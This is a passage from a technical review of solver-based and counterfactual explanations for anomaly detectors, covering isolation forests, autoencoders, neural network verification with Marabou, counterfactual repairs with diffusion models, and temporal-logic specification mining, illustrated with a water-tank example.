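Parmentier and Vidal (2021) already used this encoding in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*. They put isolation forests into mixed-integer programs, which are sets of linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Their goal was to explain ordinary classifiers rather than anomaly detectors. They searched for a small change to the input that alters the classifier's answer, and used the forest to exclude altered inputs that look like outliers. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) did the same with a forest of 50 trees, and *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) trained a separate forest for each class.

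*Isolation Forest Example*, in the documentation for the software library ocean-py, gives an example of such a proof. It concerns changes that would get a rejected application approved. The strictest cutoff in the example requires a total path length of at least 1,559.8 across the trees. The solver finds that no approved application can have a total above 514.4, so none can meet the cutoff. Explaining the tank's flag requires the same calculation, with some readings fixed.

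### Autoencoders and smooth kernels

Many autoencoders use ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum t of its inputs, then outputs max(0, t), so it is either off (output 0) or on (output t). Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. The reconstruction is therefore piecewise linear, and so is the sum of the absolute differences between the readings and their reconstructions.

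However, the usual score is the squared error, which does not have this property. For errors of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in one reading, the squares are 0, 1, 4 and 9, and no finite number of straight line segments matches that curve exactly.

A solver limited to linear constraints can still bound the squared error by using the absolute error. For n readings, the total squared error is at least the square of the total absolute error, divided by n. If a solver proves that the total absolute error of a three-reading autoencoder is at least 3, then the squared error is at least 9/3 = 3. This bound is often loose, so the explanation may include unnecessary readings. A solver that accepts quadratic constraints doesn't need this bound, because within each linear piece of the autoencoder, the cases with a squared error below a threshold form a convex region, which standard optimisation methods can search exactly.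 Either way, the proof concerns only the reconstruction error, which *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) describes as an unreliable sign of abnormality.

One-class support vector machines with smooth kernels are harder. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) describes them as computing a weighted sum of functions, each centred on a selected training case called a support vector. With the common Gaussian kernel, each function is a smooth bump that is curved everywhere, so splitting it into cases never produces a linear formula. A solver can enclose each bump between straight lines, but it can't prove anything if the enclosure is too loose. Dividing the input space into smaller boxes tightens the enclosure, but with 30 readings, halving every range just once produces more than a billion boxes.

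Linear kernels avoid the problem. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) explains the decisions of a classifier that passes difficult cases to a specialist. Explaining why a case was passed on is close to explaining an anomaly flag, because both mark a case for human attention. The explanations were shorter and took less time to compute than those from Anchors, a method that looks for sufficient features by sampling. But the classifier rejects cases because they are hard to place in a known class, and such cases may not be abnormal.

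### Why queries about neural networks are slow

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running it through the network, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method is fast in every case. This is because ReLU neurons can imitate "and", "or" and "not", so a network can encode a logic puzzle whose solutions are exactly the counterexamples.

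The difficulty comes from the number of ways the neurons can be on or off. Ten neurons can have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on-off patterns, and 40 can have up to about 1.1 trillion. Verification tools try to rule out most of these patterns without examining them.

Marabou, an open-source verifier that Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*, first calculates the range of values each neuron can take. If a neuron's weighted sum can't be negative, the neuron is always on and Marabou doesn't need to split on it. Otherwise, Marabou may have to split the query into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It narrows the ranges again in each case, discards any case that is impossible, and keeps splitting the rest. It stops if it finds a counterexample. If it discards every case without finding one, it has proved that no counterexample exists.

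The tank example shows why some queries need no splitting. Suppose the pressure ranges from 1 to 5 bar and the temperature from 0 to 40 °C. With the level and pressure fixed at their flagged values, the score must lie between 5 and 9, so the ranges alone are enough to prove that the flag stays. If only the level is fixed, the score can be anywhere from 3 to 11, so the solver has to search.

The deletion algorithm slows as it proceeds, because every reading it releases leaves more for the solver to search. Marabou is exact for piecewise-linear functions but can only approximate others. One of its modes gradually improves the approximation, but the only smooth functions that mode covers are sigmoid and tanh, not Gaussian kernels.

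### Faster explanations

Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, measured how slow this is on two small networks, one that recognised handwritten digits and one that recognised items of clothing. Both had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an image, and hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons. For each network, they took the 100 images it classified with the lowest confidence and ran Marabou for up to an hour per image on a single processor core.

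A faster version of the deletion algorithm tests groups of unimportant pixels together and searches separately for small contrastive sets. By duality, those sets also give a minimum size for any sufficient explanation. After an hour on the digits, the faster method had settled 40.4% more pixels than ordinary deletion, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller. On average, they were at most 1.61 times as large as the smallest possible explanation.

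Many runs still didn't finish until Bassan and Katz grouped neighbouring pixels into bundles and fixed or released each bundle as a whole. Every run then finished within the hour. They report an 84% improvement in timeouts on the digits, which implies that about 84% of those runs had timed out before bundling, even though the network had only 40 hidden neurons. In a plant, an engineer could bundle all the readings from one pump, which might also make the explanation easier to act on.

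Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, shrank the network instead. Their program groups neurons that behave alike and replaces them with the range of values they could produce. The smaller network, called an abstraction, outputs a range of scores for each class that always contains the full network's score. If the predicted class has the highest score throughout these ranges, the fixed pixels are enough to guarantee the full network's prediction too.

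If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive. The program then takes a counterexample from the small network and runs it through the full one. If the answer changes there too, the pixel must stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the program restores some neurons and tries again, a step called refinement.

In a simplified example with three inputs, fixing the third is enough to guarantee the full network's prediction. Merging three neurons gives a smaller network in which the predicted class scores between 17 and 59 and the other class between 4 and 28. These ranges overlap, so the smaller network can't be used to prove the guarantee. If only two neurons are merged, the ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which don't overlap, so the guarantee can be proved.

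The networks were larger than those of 2022. The digit network had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons each, and the networks for everyday objects and traffic signs combined two convolutional layers with fully connected ones. The sizes in the table are the average number of pixels in the explanation at the time limit, which was 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively.

| Images | Time, full network | Time, with abstraction | Size, full network | Size, with abstraction | Pixels in image |
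|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 | 784 |
| Everyday objects | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 | 1,024 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 | 1,024 |

The average time for a traffic sign fell from six and a half hours to just under three. Sampling is much faster. Anchors, which uses it, took about a second or less per image. But when Bassan and colleagues checked Anchors' explanations, they were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the signs and 3% of the everyday objects.

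These guarantees are weaker than the ones computed for the tank, because they cover only changes of up to 0.01 in the pixels outside the explanation, or 0.001 for the everyday objects, rather than any change. In a separate test on the digits, raising this limit from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219.

For the tank, a similar limit would be 1% of each sensor's range, or 2 cm, 0.04 bar and 0.4 °C. Changes that small can lower the score only from 7 to 6.64. The flag would stay even if no readings were fixed, so the smallest sufficient explanation would be the empty set. That result is correct for small disturbances, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know which readings caused the flag.

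Elsaleh and colleagues tried to save time by reusing work between queries. When Marabou proves that a combination of on and off neurons is impossible, their version stores that result for later queries that only add restrictions. This nearly halved the time for some verification tasks but improved explanations very little. Only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images produced any results to reuse, and for those the average explanation shrank from 849 to 844 pixels.

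### Guarantees against one particular mistake

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method for answering a narrower question. The user names one dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects the score for the wrong answer. It then looks for the most pixels, counting from the top of the ranking, that can all change slightly without the wrong answer scoring higher than the right one. The result is an "even if" guarantee. For the tank, one example is that the flag stays even if the pressure returns to 3 bar.

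Adding pixels to the set can only widen the range of possible outputs, so ViTaX can use binary search, which takes about ten solver calls for 784 pixels. It averaged 12 seconds per image on digits and 47 on traffic signs. VeriX, an earlier method that computes sufficient explanations, took 700 and 1,536 seconds. ViTaX's sets were also smaller, with 121 features versus 472 for digits and 31 versus 765 for signs.

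Comparing the set sizes isn't very meaningful, though, because VeriX fixes the features in its set and lets the others change, while ViTaX does the opposite. A small ViTaX set can mean that changing just a few more pixels would break the guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a robust model produces a large set, yet they also count small sets as better, arguing that these pinpoint the weakness. Their theorem also assumes a solver that always answers correctly, but the tests used approximate methods.

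A detector that only decides between "flag" and "no flag" has just one possible mistake in each case, so there is no choice of which mistake to target. Targeting could be useful for a detector that also names the type of fault and its urgency.

### A fault detector for satellites

Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), from the aerospace company Thales and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, studied a detector of that kind in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*. It monitors reaction wheels, the motor-driven discs that turn a satellite. The detector reads a wheel's spin rate and friction over time and reports either normal operation or one of four anomalies, A to D, each with three levels of urgency.

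It relies on a simple model of friction:

friction = dry friction × direction of spin + viscous coefficient × spin rate + noise

Dry friction comes from surfaces rubbing together in the bearings, and viscous friction from the lubricant. Anomaly B raises the viscous coefficient, while the others affect dry friction. The software divides the recording wherever the dry friction jumps, then estimates both kinds of friction within each interval. It detects A and B from the average values, and C and D from the pattern of jumps. In C, each rise is followed by a fall of about the same size. The software summarises the jumps in two histograms and passes each one to a neural network with one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons.

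On validation data, the detector caught 99.6% of the anomalies, and 97.1% of its flags were correct. Longuet and colleagues wanted to know whether its answers would hold up under noise, a drifting sensor, missing data or rescaled measurements. Each network had at most 1,024 on-off patterns, so the solver, Marabou, could always reach a definite answer.

Marabou couldn't analyse the signal processing that comes before the detectors. That part is a Python program, and the researchers knew of no tool that could formally analyse its complex calculations. Marabou also needs a range for each input, but the effect of noise on a histogram is hard to express in ranges, because a tiny disturbance can move a jump from one bar to the next or change where the software divides the recording.

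The researchers therefore estimated the effect. They made ten noisy versions of each recording, processed each one, and noted the lowest and highest value of each bar. Marabou then checked every histogram within those limits. In one example, with noise at only 0.5% of the signal's amplitude, Marabou found a histogram that changed the answer from C1 to C2, the next level of urgency.

The limits may leave out histograms that real noise would produce, so a proof doesn't guarantee that the detector withstands the noise. They may also include histograms that no noise could produce, so a counterexample doesn't show that the noise would fool the detector. Longuet and colleagues say that the limits were a rather good approximation in their experiments and changed little with more than ten repetitions.

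Both networks were more robust to uniform noise than to Gaussian or Poisson noise. Removing even half the data points made little difference for most classes. Rescaling the measurements by more than 2% often changed the class, but usually only in its urgency, and the networks still detected an anomaly. Strong Poisson noise had a much worse effect, with counterexamples in which the networks no longer detected the anomaly for up to 100% of the recordings.

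For anomaly C, the researchers also found regions of inputs where the network's answer is certain. One condition that defines such a region is that every bar stays below a limit for its class. Another uses a weighted sum, which adds up each bar's height times its position. For example, a histogram with half its jumps in the second bar and half in the fourth has a weighted sum of 3.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Other conditions | Histograms left out |
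|---|---|---|---|
| No C | 0.51 to 1 | limits on bars and on averages of 3 and 4 neighbouring bars | 4 (1.3%) |
| C1 | 1.32 to 1.83 | limits on bars | 30 (11%) |
| C3 | 2.56 to 4.29 | limits on bars | none |

Any histogram that meets the conditions for C3 gets the answer C3, whatever recording it came from. These proofs don't depend on the estimated effect of noise, because the software can compute the actual histogram and check it against the conditions. They do depend on the signal processing producing the right histogram. The researchers found no conditions that worked for C2 or any level of D.

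The C3 conditions require the jumps in friction to be mostly large, which an engineer could understand. They resemble a sufficient explanation with ranges, but Longuet and colleagues don't present them as explanations, and nothing shows that every condition is necessary.

### How many real detectors have such explanations?

No published test appears to have used a solver to compute sufficient or contrastive explanations for the flags of a trained isolation forest, autoencoder or one-class support vector machine. The main explanation tests in the four papers on explaining neural networks (Bassan and Katz, Bassan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Elsaleh and colleagues) all used ordinary image classifiers. Bassan and colleagues also tested a text classifier and a network that guides taxiing aircraft from camera images, but none of the four papers includes a test on an anomaly detector.

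Some work comes close. *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* (2022) applied a verifier to autoencoder-based models, but its purpose was to check their safety and robustness. Cuartas Granada and colleagues' automaton inspects network traffic, but it matches traffic against known signatures rather than learning what is normal.

*Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (2026) uses a solver to explain anomalies. Given an anomalous record, an integer program chooses a fixed number of conditions that are true of that record and of as few others as possible. For the tank, these might be "level at least 80 cm" and "pressure at least 4 bar". The program uses only the data, so it shows how the record stands out and would give the same result whichever detector had flagged it.

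The computation needed for the proofs could explain why nobody has run such a test on autoencoders and smooth kernels. It is a weaker explanation for isolation forests, which have had an encoding since 2021. Parmentier and Vidal's method finds altered cases within seconds, even for large tree ensembles, and the deletion algorithm would need one solver call per reading.

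## What would a normal version of the flagged case have looked like?

When a solver finds that changing the level can clear the tank's flag, it also returns an altered case, such as 50 cm, 4 bar and 30 °C. A repair uses this kind of altered case as the explanation. The engineer compares it with the flagged case and sees that the tank held 30 cm too much water. This is most useful when single readings mean little. For example, most people can compare a photograph of a scratched circuit board with a picture of the same board unscratched, even though hardly anyone can interpret a list of 400 pixels.

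*Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Sulem, Donini and colleagues, 2022) repairs a recording by adjusting the flagged stretch in small steps until the detector no longer flags it. *AR-Pro* (Ji, Xue and colleagues, 2024) adds a formal definition of what a good repair should achieve.

### Four properties of a good repair

The definition needs a score that splits into shares for the individual readings. Ji and colleagues call a score s linearly decomposable if

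s(x) = α₁(x) + … + αₙ(x) + β(x)

where αᵢ(x) is the share of reading i and β(x) is a correction for the case as a whole. The tank's score has this form, with shares of 3, 2 and 2 for the flagged case and no correction. So does an autoencoder's squared error, because each reading has its own reconstruction error. An isolation forest's score has no natural split, since one path through a tree tests several readings. (Strictly, any score fits the definition if β is the whole score and every share is zero, but then the shares are useless.)

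A threshold on each share then divides the readings into an abnormal part A and the rest, N. Each part's score is the sum of its shares plus β. Suppose every tank reading has a threshold of 2.5, so that only the level is in A. In the table, x is the flagged case, x′ is the repair and δ is a small tolerance.

| Property | Formula | Repair to 50 cm, 4 bar, 30 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Overall improvement | s(x′) < s(x) | 4 < 7 |
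| Similarity | x′ ≈ x on N | pressure and temperature unchanged |
| Localised improvement | s_A(x′) < s_A(x) | 0 < 3 |
| Non-degradation | s_N(x′) ≤ s_N(x) + δ | 4 ≤ 4 + δ |

This repair has all four properties, and its score of 4 raises no flag. But a repair can have all four properties and still be flagged. For example, lowering the level by one centimetre would give a score of 6.9.

Similarity rules out swapping the flagged case for an unrelated normal one, and non-degradation rules out correcting the level in a way that makes the other readings worse. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the properties can overlap. When β is zero, the total score changes by the sum of the changes in A and N, so localised improvement and non-degradation with δ = 0 together imply overall improvement.

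### Steering a generator

Ideally, a program would find the generator whose repairs have the lowest scores while rarely breaking any of the other three properties. Ji and colleagues consider this intractable in general, so they instead steer a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image or a recording remains. They train it only on normal examples, so its output tends to look normal.

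To make a repair, the program does three things at each step:

1. The model removes some noise from the current draft.
2. The program adjusts the draft slightly in the direction that most reduces a weighted sum of four penalties. These are the draft's anomaly score, its distance from the original on N, and the amounts by which it breaks localised improvement and non-degradation.
3. The program overwrites N with a copy of the original, to which it has added as much noise as the draft should still contain at that step.

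By the end, the model has invented only the abnormal part, in a way that fits its surroundings.

### What the tests found

Ji and colleagues tested this on two sets of product photographs, VisA with 12 kinds of product and MVTec with 15. They also used sensor recordings from two water plants (SWaT, with 51 variables, and WADI, with 127) and an industrial control testbed (HAI, with 86). They used FastFlow and EfficientAD as detectors for the images, and cut-down versions of the language models GPT-2 and Llama-2 for the recordings. The table gives the median improvement on each property over repairs by the baseline, a diffusion model without guidance.

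| Data and detector | Overall | Similarity | Localised | Non-degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisA, FastFlow | 27% | 97% | 146% | 114% |
| MVTec, FastFlow | 8% | 97% | 29% | 155% |
| VisA, EfficientAD | 4% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| MVTec, EfficientAD | 48% | 97% | 108% | 100% |
| Recordings, Llama-2 | 46% | 21% | 110% | 91% |
| Recordings, GPT-2 | 35% | −34% | 178% | 37% |

Some of these percentages mean little because FastFlow's scores can be negative, so a percentage change depends on where zero is. For VisA's candles, the average score went from −23.39 to −26.43, an improvement of 13%. Adding 100 to every score would not change the detector, but the improvement would shrink to 4%.

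The similarity result is probably due more to the copying than to the penalties. With FastFlow, the guided repairs' average distance from the original was between 8.34 and 8.41 for every VisA product, while the baseline's ranged from 253 to 658. Copying N with a fixed trace of noise would explain such uniform figures, which guidance would hardly produce. The baseline apparently did no copying, since it reversed one circuit board and dropped a printed label from another. Changing the weights of the penalties also made little difference. Ji and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but we'd expect the same result if the penalties had little effect.

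Another problem with the VisA results is that FastFlow was a poor detector there. Its average AUROC, the chance that it scores a random anomaly above a random normal image, was 0.547, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A low anomaly score from such a detector is weak evidence that the pictured product is sound.

For the recordings, the published averages allow a more basic check of whether the repairs scored lower than the flagged originals. If β is zero, the change in the total score is the sum of the changes in A and N.

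| Detector and data | Change in A | Change in N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, SWaT | −0.026 | +0.05 | +0.024 |
| Llama-2, WADI | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Llama-2, HAI | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0 |
| GPT-2, SWaT | −0.094 | +0.09 | −0.004 |
| GPT-2, WADI | −0.019 | +0.07 | +0.051 |
| GPT-2, HAI | −0.005 | +0.04 | +0.035 |

The guided repairs were far better than the baseline's, whose totals rose by 0.10 to 0.70, but on average they were no better than the original recordings. (Working back from either the guided or the baseline figures gives almost the same score for the originals, so this reading of the totals seems correct.) For WADI and HAI with Llama-2, the distance from the original on N was also 0.00, so the program may have returned the recordings nearly unchanged.

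Ji and colleagues also report that an average of 95% of the guided repairs of recordings scored below a threshold for normal data, compared with 3% for the baseline. But the original recordings had about the same average scores as the guided repairs, so many of the originals might have passed too. Ji and colleagues do show several successful repairs, in which a sensor's curve returns to normal.

Guidance raised the median time per image from 127 to 236 seconds, but speed may be the easiest of these problems to fix. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) confines a diffusion model's changes to the regions that matter for an image classifier's decision, and runs over 30 times faster than its own baseline.

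### Measured properties and proved ones

Ji and colleagues state the properties formally but don't prove that the repairs have them. They say their diffusion steps "do not guarantee" this. A program can still check any finished repair by scoring it and the original, then discard it if a property fails. For similarity, someone first has to decide how close is close enough. The check is simple arithmetic and needs no solver, but it can't show that no smaller repair exists.

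A solver can. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) describes a binary search for the nearest case with a different answer. For the tank, measure each change on the same scale as the score, so that 10 cm, 0.5 bar and 5 °C each count as 1. Returning every reading to normal costs 7, so the search starts between 0 and 7:

- Is there an unflagged case within 3.5? Yes.
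- Within 1.75? No.
- Within 2.625? Yes.
- Within 2.1875? No.

Each "no" is a proof, and the search closes in on 2.5. Without such proofs, a program can propose a much larger change than the case needs. Parmentier and Vidal compared their solver with a fast heuristic on eight datasets. The heuristic found no valid change on two of them, and on the other six its changes were 1.4 to 31.7 times as large as necessary.

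However, the smallest change often doesn't show what a normal case looks like. Lowering the tank's level to 55 cm counts as a change of 2.5 and gives a score of 4.5, so the "normal" version is exactly on the threshold. Sulem and colleagues describe the same problem for a spike in a recording, where the closest unflagged version may just be a smaller spike. They therefore return up to 100 different repairs, so the user can see how the score changes with the size of the spike.

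Solvers can also take plausibility into account. In Parmentier and Vidal's *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, the smallest changes that altered a classifier's answer often produced odd cases. An isolation forest accepted between 18% and 96% of them as plausible, depending on the dataset. Adding the forest as a constraint guaranteed that it accepted all of them, but raised the fastest solver's median times from 1–12 seconds to 9–43 seconds. It also made the changes larger. On the credit-card data, the average size of a change rose from 0.03 to 0.56.

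### Normal-looking cases that can't happen

The repair to 50 cm, 4 bar and 30 °C has all four properties, but a sealed tank can't reach that state because draining the water to 50 cm also lowers the pressure to about 3 bar. An engineer who trusted the repair would wrongly expect a healthy tank to be at 4 bar.

The similarity property makes this worse. The pressure's share of the score was below 2.5, so the pressure belongs to the part that should stay the same. A repair to 50 cm and 3 bar is physically right, yet it counts as less similar than the impossible repair. This happens because the properties treat the abnormal part as separable from the rest, which is reasonable for a scratch on a circuit board but much less so for sensors whose readings are physically linked.

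Learned measures of plausibility only partly solve this. Sulem and colleagues reward smooth recordings, but a smooth recording can still break Boyle's law. An outlier detector helps only if it has learned how level and pressure change together. *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2020) uses such detectors to test its explanations, but warns that they can be an imperfect proxy for plausibility. When engineers know the physical law, they can give it to the solver as a constraint, at least if it is roughly linear.

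Another approach is to compare the edited recording with real data. *PUPAE* (2024) defines an explanation as the smallest edit that makes an anomaly similar to a particular stretch of the normal training data, which the user can then look up. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) keeps a generated recording close to its nearest real neighbours in the desired class, using a distance that tolerates small shifts in time. Both still produce an edited recording, which could combine values that never occur together.

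The simplest option is to show an unedited recording of normal operation. *Improving Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Lambert, 2025) compared this with a search for an artificial repair, using SWaT data in which the attacked sensors are known. Picking the best recorded sample took about a quarter of the time and did almost as well. Both methods ranked the attacked sensor first in three of the four anomalies. In the fourth, which involved three attacked components, both ranked one of them first but another 13th or 14th out of 51 variables. Four attacks are too few for firm conclusions. Recorded samples also have the advantage of showing states the plant was actually in. The drawback is that the closest normal recording may differ from the flagged one in ways unrelated to the fault, such as the weather that day.

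### Judging a repair

No photograph shows what a damaged product would have looked like undamaged, so researchers have to judge repaired images indirectly. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator that produces several repaired versions of each anomalous image. In one test, an image is normal if its digit is red or is a 1, so a green 7 can become a red 7 or a green 1. A heatmap of the green 7 highlights only its horizontal bar and doesn't show the role of colour.

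They measure whether the detector can distinguish repairs from normal images, how realistic the repairs are, whether the alternatives differ from each other, and whether a detector trained on repairs instead of normal images still works. These measures can disagree sharply. For one detector, which learned what is normal from a single class of everyday photographs, such as ships, the generator produced repairs that the detector scored as normal but that didn't look normal. The detector couldn't distinguish them from real normal images (AUROC 49.9%), yet by a standard measure of realism they were three times as far from normal images as the anomalies were. A detector trained on the repairs reached an AUROC of only 54.8%, compared with 95.9% for one trained on real images.

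An engineer can still learn a lot about a detector from a repair that doesn't look normal. Liznerski and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the normal digits from blue anomalies only. Its repairs looked roughly normal for a blue zero, but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight. The classifier had learned to detect blue, and its AUROC on anomalies of all colours was 75%, compared with 98% for a detector trained on more varied examples.

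Human judgement is a stricter test of realism. Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, studied programs that turn brain scans with tumours, strokes and other abnormalities into healthy-looking ones. They propose three measures:

- how well a program reproduces healthy scans it has not seen before
- how close its repaired scans are, as a group, to healthy ones
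- how well it preserves healthy tissue while changing the diseased area

A program that just copies its input scores very well on the first measure but about zero on the third, because it leaves the disease in place.

Sixteen radiologists each rated 180 images, of which 30 were real scans without visible disease and the rest came from five programs. They rated the real scans only slightly more realistic than the generated ones. The first measure agreed very closely with their ratings of realism and quality, and the second agreed somewhat less closely with their ratings of health. Bercea and colleagues couldn't test the third this way because the radiologists didn't see the original scans, so they could judge whether a repair looked like a healthy brain, but not whether it looked like that patient's brain without the disease. The programs also worked on single slices, and Bercea and colleagues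 note that slices generated this way often don't fit together in three dimensions, even when each one looks good.

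## Which thresholds and time limits separate normal recordings from flagged ones?

A repair shows what a single flagged case could have looked like. When a plant has kept many recordings, a program can instead look for a limit that holds in the normal recordings but not in the flagged ones. Researchers call this search specification mining. For example, the program might find that the tank usually drains to 55 cm within 38 seconds but took 47 this time. An engineer can check those times with a stopwatch.

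### Formulas with open numbers

Parametric STL (PSTL) is STL with parameters in place of some of the numbers, which can be thresholds, such as the 55 cm, or time limits, such as the 38 seconds. Filling in all the parameters gives an ordinary STL formula. In *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022) use the term "validity domain" for the set of parameter values with which a recording satisfies the formula.

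Here is a formula for the tank with one open number, T:

eventually, from 0 to T seconds after the pump stops, level < 55 cm

If a recording satisfies this formula for T = 30, it also satisfies it for T = 31, because the longer window includes every moment of the shorter one. As T grows, the result can therefore change only once, from violated to satisfied. If the formula uses "always" instead of "eventually", the result can change only from satisfied to violated, because a longer window adds moments at which the level might be too high.

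This allows a program to find the changeover by bisection. Suppose a recording takes 47 seconds to fall below 55 cm and the program knows only that the answer is between 0 and 60:

- T = 30: not satisfied
- T = 45: not satisfied
- T = 52.5: satisfied
- T = 48.75: satisfied
- T = 46.875: not satisfied

Five checks narrow the range to less than two seconds, and ten would narrow it to 0.06 seconds. For such a simple formula, the program could read the time directly off the recording. Bisection is more useful when the formula has nested operators, because checking a formula on a recording is still easy, while calculating the validity domain exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the formula's size.

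The same idea works with several open numbers. If the threshold is open too, the formula becomes "the level falls below L cm within T seconds". A recording that violates it for L = 55 and T = 40 also violates it for any L up to 55 and any T up to 40, so one check rules out a rectangle of values. Bartocci and colleagues describe programs that keep adding such rectangles until the undecided area is small enough.

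In some formulas, raising a threshold p makes one part harder to satisfy and another part easier, so bisection can miss the values that work. For example, a recording that starts at 60 cm and ends at 50 cm satisfies "the level starts above p and ends below p" for p = 55, but not for p = 45 or p = 65.

### Five normal recordings and a flagged one

Suppose the level took 18, 21, 24, 26 and 29 seconds to fall below 55 cm in five normal recordings, and 47 seconds in the flagged one. Any time limit T from 29 seconds up to but not including 47 separates the flagged recording from the normal ones.

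The tightest limit, 29 seconds, fits the normal recordings most closely, but a healthy tank that later takes 30 seconds would violate it. The middle limit, 38 seconds, leaves 9 seconds on either side. It allows the 30-second tank, but also a tank that takes 37 seconds because its drain is starting to clog. No recording took between 29 and 47 seconds, so the six recordings can't be used to choose between these limits. The choice depends on whether a false alarm or a missed fault would be worse.

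Without the flagged recording, even more values of T would be possible, because T = 1,000 fits the five normal recordings as well as 29 does. Bartocci and colleagues describe this risk of over-generalising from normal examples alone. One remedy is to require a tight fit, so that a small change to some number in the formula would make the recording violate it.

A second formula separates the same recordings. The level peaked at 62 cm or less in every normal recording and at 80 cm in the flagged one, so "the level always stays at or below P" works for any P from 62 cm up to but not including 80 cm. Both formulas contain one comparison and separate the recordings without error, but an engineer would act on them differently because the time limit suggests a blocked drain and the peak suggests a pump that ran too long.

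The drain rates favour the pump as the explanation. If the level peaks when the pump stops, the normal tanks fell at most 7 cm in at least 18 seconds, a rate of at most 0.39 cm per second. The flagged tank fell 25 cm in 47 seconds, or 0.53 cm per second. It drained faster than any of the normal tanks and took longer only because it started higher. A program that checks only which formulas separate the recordings would not do this calculation.

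### Searching for the form as well as the numbers

In the tank example, a person chose the form of each formula, and only the number had to be found. In *Temporal Logics for Learning and Detection of Anomalous Behavior*, Kong, Jones and Belta search for both the form and the numbers. Their program takes recordings labelled normal or anomalous and looks for a formula that the normal ones satisfy and the anomalous ones violate.

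The program starts with the simplest formulas, which say that one variable is always or eventually above or below a threshold within a time window, with the threshold and window not yet set. With two variables, there are eight of these. The program ranks one formula lower than another if every recording that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, whatever values the parameters take. "Always below 55" therefore ranks lower than "eventually below 55" for the same window, and "A and B" ranks lower than A, which ranks lower than "A or B". This ordering forms an infinite graph with strict formulas at the bottom and permissive ones at the top, and the program builds only the parts it needs.

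For each formula in the graph, the program then looks for the parameter values with the lowest cost:

cost = average of max(0, ε − p × r) + λ × number of comparisons

Here r is the recording's robustness, p is 1 for a normal recording and −1 for an anomalous one, ε is a small margin, and λ sets how heavily longer formulas are penalized. The first part, called hinge loss, is zero when the formula classifies a recording correctly by a margin of at least ε, and grows with the size of the mistake. Without the second part, the formula could become as complicated as the recordings.

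Suppose the tank's level falls by 0.2 cm per second in the slowest normal recording and by 0.5 cm per second in the flagged one around the time they pass 55 cm. With T = 38, the slowest normal recording reaches 53.2 cm within the window, so its robustness is 1.8. The flagged one only reaches 59.5 cm, so its robustness is −4.5. Both losses are zero if ε is 0.1. With T = 20, the slowest normal recording has a robustness of −1.8 and a loss of 1.9. Every T from 29.5 to 46.8 gives both recordings a loss of zero, so the loss is no lower in the middle of that range than at its ends.

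The program searches for the thresholds and time limits by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps the improvements. Early on, it also accepts some changes for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre solution. If no formula is accurate enough, the program drops the worst-scoring ones and combines the rest with good simple formulas. It uses "and", which makes a formula stricter, when the formula misses too many anomalies, and "or" when there are too many false alarms. (The paper swaps these two in its account of the basic method but has them right for the online version.) The program first tries combinations of the formulas that scored best, and stops when it finds one that is accurate enough or when the formulas reach a maximum length.

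The simplest formulas have no parents, so the program tries them in random order. When two of them separate the recordings equally well, as with the tank's draining time and peak level, chance can determine which one the engineer sees. The deletion algorithm for sufficient explanations had a similar problem, but running it further could list the missing alternatives, whereas this program stops without looking for them.

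### Ships in a harbour

Kong and colleagues tested the method on simulated ships entering a harbour. In 50 recordings, the ship sailed normally between a peninsula and an island to the port. In 25, it made a detour to the island, as human traffickers might. In another 25, it approached a ferry, loitered and returned to sea, as a terrorist planting a bomb might.

The program took 22 minutes to find a formula that misclassified 9.5% of recordings. It uses the ship's position on a map, where x and y are in units of 10 metres. In plain words, a ship is normal if there is some moment in the first 320 minutes such that

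- y stays above 21.73 from 28 to 227 minutes after that moment, and
- x stays below 34.51 from 308 to 313 minutes after it.

The first condition keeps the ship away from the island and the second keeps it from going back to sea. The learned limits don't match the map very well. In a formula that Kong and colleagues wrote by hand, a normal ship reaches the port, whose edge is at x = 25. The learned limit of 34.51 is about 95 metres short of that edge, but still close enough to tell these ships apart.

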